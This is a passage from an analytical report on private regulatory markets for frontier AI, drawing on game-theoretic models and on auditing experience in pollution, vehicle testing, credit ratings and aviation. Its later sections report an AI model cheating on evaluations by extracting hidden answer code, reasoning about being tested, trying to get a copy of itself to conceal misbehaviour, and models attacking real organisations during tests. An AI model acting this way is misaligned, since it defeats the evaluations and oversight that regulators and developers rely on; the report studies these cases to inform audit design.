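Bova and colleagues also replace the private regulators with a government agency that has the same detection rate. The agency deters more unsafe conduct than the market. In the dilemma zone, every company becomes safe because the agency is never lenient. But the agency also remains strict where regulation is harmful in the model, while private regulators stop investing there because they would lose their payments. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer the market when the size of the risk is unknown.

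This result depends heavily on the measure of welfare. In the basic model, society's welfare is the sum of the AI companies' earnings, so harm to anyone else doesn't count. In the paper's example, language models have a 50% risk of disaster and a speed advantage of 4. The dilemma zone for that advantage starts at a risk of 75%, so by this measure society is better off if companies skip safety and accept an even chance of disaster.

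They average welfare over all risks from 0 to 100% and all speed advantages from 1 to 5, weighting each combination equally. By Han and colleagues' formulas, about 60% of those combinations fall where the model favours skipping safety and about 27% in the dilemma zone, so an agency that is always strict will look excessive on average.

Bova and colleagues recognise the problem and later include harm to outsiders in the model. Once this harm reaches about 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner, a regulatory market improves welfare much more, and overregulation soon stops being a serious concern. But including this harm also removes most of the market's advantage over the agency. For systems that could injure many people who never used them, the model supports strict regulation more than it supports private regulation in particular.

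The model also assumes that the agency is rigid. A real agency could inspect less where it found little danger, although Ball and others who distrust agencies would doubt that it would do so.

### A market with a handful of frontier developers

Some of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI well. Developers work closely with outside testers and know roughly how thorough they are, so it is reasonable to assume that companies can see whether their regulator is strict. The race for a large prize is also realistic.

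Copying is less realistic, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a model probably thinks ahead instead of imitating a randomly chosen competitor, as Bova and colleagues admit in a footnote. Their main result still holds if everyone thinks ahead. The bounty still fails, while a regulator under Vigilant Incentives knows that if it is lenient, its clients will misbehave and it will lose the payment, so it stays strict and no longer drifts slowly back to leniency.

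The number of companies matters more. In the journal version, Vigilant Incentives still help when there are 10 companies instead of 50, but less. The companies' behaviour becomes more erratic, and strict auditors are scarcer in the dilemma zone, where they would do the most good. The 10-company case is closer to reality, since there are fewer than ten frontier developers. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference, but only because the auditors in the model don't compete with one another. Bova et al. expect that if they did, a small number of auditors would mean even fewer strict ones.

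The model also assumes that a regulator's cost of being strict rises with each client, whereas much of the real cost is fixed. Suppose a team able to test frontier models costs $20 million a year however many clients it has. A regulator with all five frontier developers as clients needs $4 million per client, and one with a single client needs $20 million. The government could keep its payments low by allowing a monopoly, or pay several times as much to have competing regulators.

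Collusion is also easier when the companies and regulators all know each other. Bova and colleagues leave collusion out of their model, but they warn that if the prize for being first is large, a company could offer its regulator more than the government does. They think a market with many regulators would be harder to capture than a single agency, but that doesn't help much if the market has only two or three.

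Finally, the model has only one government, but frontier developers sell in many countries. If one country pays regulators to be strict and another doesn't, two companies in the same race may face different regulators, and a company that stays safe can lose to a foreign rival that doesn't.

### Later models

The closest follow-up adds users. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations: users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers and regulators. Without special incentives, regulators are always better off cutting corners, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers. Alalawi and colleagues then reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. A strict regulator's advantage over a lenient one becomes

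−*c*<sub>R</sub> + *x*(1 − *y*)(*b*<sub>fo</sub> − *v*),

where *c*<sub>R</sub> is the cost of regulating properly, *x* the share of users who trust AI, *y* the share of developers who are safe, *b*<sub>fo</sub> the reward and *v* the regulator's cost of punishing a developer. Suppose everyone uses AI, *c*<sub>R</sub> is 1 and *v* is 0.5. When half of developers are unsafe, the reward has to exceed 2.5. When only 5% are unsafe, it has to exceed 20.5. This is the same weakness as the bounty's, because success makes the reward harder to earn.

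Even so, the reward produces some safe development in this model, provided AI isn't too risky for its users. One likely reason for the difference is that developers here can respond only to how common strict regulators are, not to the particular regulator they face, so a strict regulator still catches some unsafe developers. The case against bounties is therefore strongest where companies know their regulator well, as frontier developers would.

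Alalawi and colleagues' other solution resembles Vigilant Incentives. Regulators receive funding only when people use AI, and users refuse to trust a system whose regulator has a bad reputation. A regulator can then benefit from being strict even when every developer is safe, because strictness protects its funding. This solution works if regulating isn't too expensive and users know how well each regulator has performed. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and commentators, who could supply this information by investigating regulators. But users' choices do little to protect people harmed by a system they don't use.

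*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a way to judge auditors without relying on the government. Several auditors vote on whether an add-on for a language model is safe, and those on the losing side forfeit part of a deposit. In a simulation with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, the fully honest ones increased their deposits from 100 to about 189 tokens over 600 rounds, while those who were right 80% of the time reached about 148. The malicious ones lost almost all of theirs. Like Vigilant Incentives, the scheme punishes auditors for wrong verdicts, but it assumes that most auditors are honest. If most of them missed the same danger, an auditor that noticed it would lose part of its deposit.

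These models broadly support paying regulators for reliable judgement rather than for catching violations, but they are all theoretical and don't test the incentives on real regulators.

### When companies choose their regulator

Bova and colleagues' model matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, so it doesn't represent the race to the bottom directly. The race appears only as the assumption that strict regulators earn less, which the authors justify partly by expecting companies to pay more for a favourable evaluation. In the journal version, they say that the model doesn't explain what determines competition between regulators. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play a similar game, still lists competition between regulatory agencies as a subject for future work.

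The companies' baseline earnings give a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose two rivals both have strict regulators, so both are safe and earn 49. If one moves to a lenient regulator and skips safety, it earns 60 and its rival earns −1. The rival then does better by moving too, which leaves both with 30, less than they would earn if neither could move.

A company in this position would pay a lenient regulator up to 11 more than a strict one. If fees and earnings are in the same units, the regulator could then gain up to 12 from leniency, including the 1 it saves by not being strict. The government's payment would have to be ten times the baseline 1.2 to outweigh this, even if the government discovered every failure. Ball's shared revocation penalty targets the company's incentive instead, by making a lenient regulator risky to hire. The licensing authority could also assign regulators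 to companies, as the model in effect does, but companies would then lose the freedom to switch that is supposed to make regulators compete.

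## How private inspectors and certifiers have performed in other industries

In 2009 and 2010, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested assigning inspectors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. The trial covered hundreds of factories, and researchers measured the results. Factories were selected at random to come under the new rules, so the trial gives firmer evidence than the history of credit ratings or aircraft certification, where many things went wrong at once.

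### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a scheme set up by the Gujarat High Court has required the state's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A factory that files no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

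As safeguards, the scheme requires audit teams to have qualified staff and to get a new certificate every two years. A team may audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates, and their reports for other factories can become void. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' figures. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

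Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
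2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

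Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of the factories that had hired their own auditors. The legal limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors had apparently invented figures that were good enough to pass without looking suspicious. They also reported fewer very clean factories than the colleges found, perhaps because making up a figure was cheaper than measuring one.

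The table converts the researchers' estimates for eight pollutants into numbers per 100 readings.

| Per 100 readings | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| Violations missing from the auditors' reports | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Auditors hired by the factories left out about two-thirds of the violations, while auditors under the reformed system left out about one in seven. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

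Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied. This shows that a firm can mislead the regulator about one factory and be fairly truthful about another, so the reform didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. The experiment doesn't refute some psychologists' argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, because random assignment also broke up those relationships.

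About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the reformed system, mainly because wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories seem to have cut pollution the most, probably because the Board reserves its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

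Honest audits could change behaviour because the Board was willing to act on evidence. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had lost their water or electricity at least once as a punishment. Accurate reports would probably have had much less effect if the Board had never punished anyone.

The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so how much each contributed is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with some re-checks. An assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, since the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This fits the formal models, in which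 paying regulators for reliable judgement worked better than paying them for each violation. But the timing of the bonuses wasn't random, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

The reform cost about 21,000 rupees more per audit, not counting the re-checks, and the researchers raised the money. A permanent scheme would need a levy or public funds, and factories and auditors would have more than two years to find ways around it.

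### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

The evidence on competition comes from New York State, which licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete by charging less.

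Private vehicle inspection facilities could compete for customers by being lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year, and a regular customer was worth far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year.

Each additional competing facility within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

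The study was observational, and busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in other ways. But several comparisons suggest that leniency caused the higher pass rates. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other facilities were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch. Its effect on new facilities was about four times as large as its effect on established ones.

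A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets some of the self-checks that the car's computer runs. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with up to two of these checks incomplete. Newer cars could have no more than one incomplete, which made their test harder to fake. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. The stricter rule seems to have removed most of the harm from competition.

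The figure of one car in a hundred covers only the extra leniency from one more rival nearby. Even a garage with no close rivals can lose customers to one farther away, so it also has a reason to be lenient. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

New York did supervise its inspectors, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some undercover. These audits and customer complaints led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. The threat of losing a licence did not prevent the pattern Bennett and colleagues found.

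Fixed prices left New York's garages with few ways to compete besides leniency. Private AI regulators could compete on price, but that might not keep them strict. Auditors in Gujarat set their own prices, and competition pushed those prices below the cost of an honest audit. Restricting the market to nonprofits might not solve the problem either. Snyder, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that competition led nonprofit liver-transplant centres to exaggerate how ill their patients were.

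### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for these ratings, and they wanted to know if a borrower was about to default. In the 1930s, American regulators began to restrict banks to bonds with sufficiently good ratings. In 1973 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a few approved agencies, and other financial rules soon relied on the same agencies.

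During the 1970s, credit rating agencies started charging borrowers instead of investors. The law required borrowers to have a good rating to sell their debt to banks and pension funds, so a good rating was valuable to them even if it was wrong. Frank Partnoy, a legal scholar whom Clark and Hadfield cite, says borrowers were buying a "regulatory license".

There were signs that credit ratings were unreliable long before 2008. A bond issue from Orange County, California, had the highest possible rating a few months before the county filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and Enron had high ratings until its collapse in 2001. In the financial crisis, credit rating agencies very quickly downgraded whole classes of mortgage-backed securities from AAA to junk.

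The SEC approved credit rating agencies without directly overseeing their work. It also shielded them from lawsuits by people who relied on their ratings, and courts accepted the argument that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC more power over the agencies but prohibited it from regulating their methods or the content of their ratings.

The case of the rating agencies supports Clark and Hadfield's conclusion that regulatory markets need strong oversight, but it is also evidence against letting companies pay their own inspectors. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Competition didn't help either. According to Bennett and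 colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market.

Reputation does not always discourage leniency in private certification, though supporters often expect it to. After errors forced Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors, according to research by Baghai and Becker that Clark and Hadfield cite. Borrowers chose the agency, and they had little reason to punish it for being too generous.

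In 2010 Congress created an office within the SEC to review each approved credit rating agency every year. As of 2019, the office's public reports didn't name the agencies that had broken the rules, and it couldn't bring enforcement cases. The SEC had approved ten agencies, but Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market. So many financial rules relied on their ratings that a threat to withdraw their approved status was hardly credible. A threat to revoke a private AI regulator's license could also lack credibility if its clients included most frontier developers.

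### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing case, the inspectors worked for the company they were inspecting. The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' staff to help certify aircraft. Under an older system, the manufacturer paid these engineers, but the FAA appointed them and they reported directly to it. The FAA later began approving units within manufacturers and let each unit choose and manage its own staff.

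Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Their new flight-control software behaved in poorly documented ways in rare situations, and pilots had not had adequate training for it. Journalists later reported that Boeing managers had discouraged employees from reporting safety problems they had noticed with the software. FAA managers had also pressed their own staff to approve parts of the aircraft quickly.

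Government investigators had warned about the FAA's oversight for years. In 2011 they reported 45 cases in which the FAA had missed failures in safety certification. In 2015 they found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing work on the agency's behalf, and had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Inspectors concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of critical safety systems. The FAA had no staffing model for its Boeing office, so it couldn't tell whether the office had enough people.

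The underfunding that Hadfield and Clark emphasise was only part of the problem, because more inspectors would not have helped much if FAA managers ignored them. In 2012 investigators confirmed complaints that managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account. In one case, staff recommended removing the administrator of Boeing's certification unit, and their superiors reversed the decision.

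In their 2019 paper, Clark and Hadfield imagine that Boeing's safety staff had instead formed an independent start-up under FAA supervision. Its engineers would no longer have taken orders from managers who wanted the aircraft approved quickly, which would have been a real improvement. But because very few companies make large airliners, the start-up would probably have depended on Boeing for much of its income, and could have feared losing its main customer despite being legally independent.

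### Medical devices and English lawyers

Clark and Hadfield also describe two cases that are more promising. In one, the single-audit programme for medical devices, a private auditor inspects a manufacturer on behalf of several countries. The manufacturer hires and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's ordinary system, but the countries set the standards and their officials observe some of the audits. By August 2018 the programme had 14 approved or provisionally approved auditors.

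This arrangement has two potential advantages over a national one. An auditor that wanted to get away with poor work would have to deceive or capture several governments, and one that lost its authorisation would lose a worldwide business. But Clark and Hadfield said in 2019 that it was too early to judge the programme. Thousands of manufacturers had joined, which shows that the programme was convenient for them but is little evidence of whether devices had become safer.

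The other case is legal services in England and Wales. In 2001 a government review found that the rules of lawyers' professional bodies restricted competition and harmed consumers. A 2007 reform made these bodies separate regulating lawyers from representing them, and put a new Legal Services Board in charge of approving regulators. The Board can control the regulators' fees, intervene in their work and seek to cancel their approval. By 2019 there were nine approved regulators.

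The reform achieved some of its aims. New kinds of legal business gained about a third of the market within three to six years, and they were more innovative and had more satisfied customers than traditional firms. But the regulators mostly continued to regulate as they had before. The case shows that a public board can supervise several private regulators without an obvious collapse in standards. But switching regulators was so difficult that they hardly competed for clients, so the case isn't evidence that regulators stay strict under competition.

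### Who picks, who pays and who re-checks

| Case | Who picks the inspector? | Who pays? | Who re-checks? | Who is liable for bad inspections? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | The auditor can lose its certificate | Auditors left out about two-thirds of violations |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges | The auditor can also lose pay for inaccuracy | Auditors left out about one in seven violations, and pollution fell |
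| New York vehicle tests | The driver | The driver | The state, partly undercover | The garage can lose its licence | More cars passed where there were more rivals |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The borrower | The borrower | No effective public oversight | Almost nobody, because of legal protection | High ratings for debt that collapsed |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, inadequately | Mainly Boeing itself | Two crashes after years of warnings about oversight |
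| Medical device audits | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Officials from several countries | The auditor can lose its authorisation | Many manufacturers joined, but the effect on safety was unclear |
| English legal services | The lawyer or firm, with little real choice | The lawyer or firm | The Legal Services Board | The regulator can lose its approval | More competition among firms, little among regulators |

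The strongest result comes from the only case in which the inspected company neither picked nor paid the inspector. New York re-checked its inspectors and took away licences, but this wasn't enough while drivers could choose which inspector to use. The comparison is rough because these industries differ in many other ways. These cases also probably make private inspection look worse than it is, because researchers and journalists have more reason to write about an inspector that missed a disaster than about one that has done good work for decades.

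Hadfield and Clark's proposal for AI most closely resembles New York's system, because companies would choose and pay their regulators under government supervision. Required outcomes and the transfer of test results between regulators would be useful additions, but companies would still have a reason to look for lenient regulators.

Regulatory markets could borrow from Gujarat without giving up competition. The licensing authority could collect a fee from every AI company, assign the regulators itself, and give more clients to the ones whose work proved accurate and affordable. Regulators would still have a reason to develop better methods, but they would be trying to impress the authority instead of the companies they regulate.

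Ball's certifiers would also depend on developers to choose them, and probably to pay them. His commission would audit them periodically, but none of his seven elements would make a certifier compensate victims for its mistakes. His safe harbour resembles the legal value of credit ratings, since a certificate would protect a developer whether or not the certifier's tests were any good. His shared penalty for a certifier's clients would give developers some reason to avoid lenient certifiers. But Gujarat's ordinary system had a similar rule, under which one inaccurate report could void an auditor's reports for other factories, and auditors there still left out about two-thirds of violations. Such a penalty is unlikely to work if hardly anyone checks the certifiers.

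Under Tomei and colleagues' proposal, the company would still pick and pay its insurer, but the insurer would bear much of the cost of a bad inspection. Investors and large buyers could also commission their own audits. This would resemble the original credit rating business, in which the people who relied on the ratings paid for them.

### From wastewater to AI models

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same place soon afterwards. Some AI audits could be re-checked in a similar way. If a certifier reported that a model refused 95% of dangerous requests, another team could repeat the test on the same version of the model. Developers update their models often, so they would have to keep that version available. A repeat test could expose invented or careless results, but it couldn't show that the test was a good measure of safety.

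The lessons from Gujarat should apply best to AI in hiring or lending, where an authority could compare many companies and regulators. If there were five frontier developers, each audited once a year, re-checking 20% of audits would mean re-checking only one a year. It would be better to re-check part of every audit. If an audit contained 1,000 tests, a second team could repeat 200 chosen at random, which would be enough to catch widespread fabrication.

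The reasons inspectors are lenient probably apply to AI more readily than the remedies do. Inspectors in Gujarat and New York were lenient even though anyone with the right equipment could have caught them. An AI certifier that overlooked a rare danger might go undetected for years, so it would have less to fear. A government could take away developers' power to choose and pay their certifiers even if it didn't yet know how to measure safety. But if the government couldn't re-check the certifiers' work, a certifier with a guaranteed fee might do less of it.

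## Whether AI safety can be measured well enough to license regulators

Every version of the proposal works only if someone can measure safety. Hadfield and Clark's licensing authority must determine whether a private regulator achieves the required outcome, Ball's commission must recognise a negligent certifier, and Tomei and colleagues' insurers must know which developers are riskier. The payments in Bova and colleagues' model work only if the government discovers the violations that regulators missed.

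The most direct measure of safety is how often something goes wrong. This works for taxi crashes and bank fraud, but disasters caused by frontier AI should be so rare that an almost empty record would be weak evidence of safety.

### What an accident-free record shows

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Call one model in use for one year a model-year, and suppose that incidents happen independently at a constant yearly rate *r*. The chance of seeing none in *n* model-years is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

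e<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose a government wants each model's yearly chance of a disaster to stay below 1 in 1,000. Showing this from the track record alone would take 3,000 model-years without a disaster, or 600 years with five frontier models. The table compares this with a field where 1,000 similar systems are in use.

| Yearly limit for each system | Incident-free system-years needed | Time with 5 systems | Time with 1,000 systems |
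|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 6 years | 11 days |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60 years | About 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 years | 3 years |

The authority would need even longer to judge each private regulator separately. It would need 1,500 years to judge a regulator responsible for two of the five models.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower the upper bound on the rate of disasters. If a model has a billion conversations in a year and none leads to a disaster, the upper bound is three disasters per billion conversations, which is still three a year.

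Developers also change their models often, so much of a long record would describe models no longer in use. A clean record with last year's model is only weak evidence about a more capable one.

The authority would learn much more from a disaster than from a clean record. If the true rate were 1 disaster per 1,000 models per year, five models would have only about a 0.5% chance of causing one in their first year, so a disaster that early would strongly suggest a higher rate. The authority could then revoke the regulator's licence, but only after the harm the regulator was supposed to prevent had occurred.

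Less serious events are more common and easier to count. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in aviation and other safety-critical industries, near misses often give early warning of a disaster. An authority could compare private regulators by their clients' near misses, but nobody knows how many AI near misses to expect for each disaster, or whether the same weaknesses cause both. For now, licensing would have to rest mostly on indirect evidence. The main candidates are tests of models, written arguments that a system is safe, and audits of how companies work.

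### Three measurements of one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. One of its main measures is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

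The result depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, and beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it without data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

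Suppose a licence required certifiers to demand extra security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. A certifier that counted cheating as failure would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that discarded attempts involving cheating would not. Both choices are defensible, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a well-hidden key also takes skill, possibly of a more worrying kind. A developer would have good reason to hire the first certifier.

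The authority could prescribe a single scoring method, which would stop developers from choosing whichever one favours them but wouldn't make the estimate accurate. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so the authority would have to prescribe the wording too. It would then be writing detailed technical rules, the job that Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to take over.

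METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. This may well be right, but METR based it on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A licensing authority would have to decide how far to trust a private regulator whose conclusions relied partly on figures from the company it regulates.

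METR's time-horizon estimates have also become less certain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, and the top of the range was about five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom, even with METR's usual scoring.

A time horizon measures what a model can do, which is only part of safety. A model that can't carry out a dangerous task is safe in that respect, however badly it behaves. METR therefore concentrates on capability, but expects a model's intentions and habits to matter more as capability grows. A private regulator would then have to show that a model won't carry out a dangerous task it is capable of, or that the developer's safeguards would stop it.

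AI safety is hard to measure because tests can only show a minimum level of danger. If a tester finds that a model helps with a cyberattack, the model can do at least that. If ten testers find nothing, an eleventh might still succeed with a better method. In their review of current practice, Brundage and colleagues add that a developer may update a model halfway through an evaluation, replace it with a weaker version when demand is high, or limit how many questions a tester can ask.

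### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

A safety test could be much less informative if an unsafe model can recognise it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an authority initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. If the model can't recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that it is unsafe to about 2.4%. But if an unsafe model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only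 to about 18%. The model would receive the same certificate in both cases, although passing is almost no evidence of safety in the second.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one way, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for a licensing authority that wants a simple score, because if a private regulator's clients report half as many violations as last year, their models may have become either safer or better at hiding what they do. METR says that telling which has happened takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers normally don't get before a release.

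Some of a developer's training practices are easier to check than a model's intentions. OpenAI avoids penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the working it produces before an answer, because penalties could teach the model to conceal its plans. A private regulator with access to training records could verify that OpenAI follows this practice. Confirmation would be useful evidence, although a model might still hide things for other reasons.

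The developer might also cheat. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests. A developer could submit a safer version of a model than the one it sells, or train on the test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on material from an evaluation. A licence could require this guarantee and make regulators check that the tested model is the one in use. Neither measure would help if the model had learned to detect tests without anyone intending it.

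### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked Hugging Face and three other organisations during tests. An outside evaluator had misconfigured some of these tests, so an evaluator's independence from the developer did not guarantee its competence.

These cases complicate the plan to make private testing compulsory. In a larger market, more organisations would test dangerous abilities, sometimes with the model's usual safeguards switched off. Tests also need to resemble real conditions, or a model may recognise them as tests and the results may not apply outside them. But a more realistic test can do more damage if its containment fails.

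A licensing authority could at least measure how well a regulator contains the AI systems it tests. Tests are far more frequent than disasters, so they provide more data. By the rule of three, an evaluator that ran 300 comparable tests without an escape could show with about 95% confidence that its escape rate was below 1%. The authority could refuse a licence to evaluators that didn't isolate their tests properly. It would need its own way to learn of escapes, because an evaluator that caused one would have a strong reason to hide it or blame the developer.

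The incidents also showed what the models would do when a real target was within reach, which a planned test might not have shown, and companies and investigators could examine the records afterwards. But counting incidents would be a poor way to rank developers, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more of them than one that doesn't.

### Safety cases and company audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them in other safety-critical industries. An AI developer might argue that its model can't plan a serious cyberattack, that its safeguards would block most attempts anyway, and that its staff would notice the rest. A private regulator could examine each claim and ask what would happen if it were wrong.

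This is better than a single test score because it makes the assumptions visible. However, it can't easily show that the risk is below a very low limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the model has a 10% yearly chance of causing a disaster. That alone adds 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000, to the yearly risk, which uses up the whole limit in the earlier example. The private regulator would have to be more than 99% sure that the reasoning is sound, even though experts still disagree about the methods.

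Auditors of company practice ask different questions, such as who can stop a release and whether the company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company because a correct finding about one system can be misleading. An auditor might approve a developer's main product while the developer runs a riskier version internally, or approve its public service while the model is stored in a data centre that is poorly protected against theft. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

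Auditors can already verify most of a company's compliance with its own safety rules by reading records and interviewing staff, whereas they cannot yet verify a disaster rate. But those rules may be too weak. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely, which gives an auditor little to verify. They also say that the field has no accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough.

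Four proposed AI Assurance Levels would show how much confidence an audit deserves. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough, and its dates are as given in January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months, with outside access to the model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and practices that differ from the paperwork | Already |
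| 2 | Months, with logs, safety cases and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed models | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

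They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The fourth is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels would make certificates easier to compare, and a licensing authority could forbid a private regulator from claiming more confidence than its access justified. But the levels mainly describe how sure an auditor can be about what a company does. An auditor at the fourth level could be nearly certain that a developer uses a particular safeguard and still not know whether the safeguard would stop a model more capable than any before it.

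### Who can audit a frontier developer today

Only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. Most are at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Developers have given some nonprofits deeper access than usual, including METR, which tests how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research. SecureBio and Irregular also evaluate frontier models.

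Evaluators depend on the developer for access, and most can only send a model questions and read its answers, often for a few weeks at most. OpenAI gave METR more access for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards, the model's unedited chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's access is closest to the first assurance level. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

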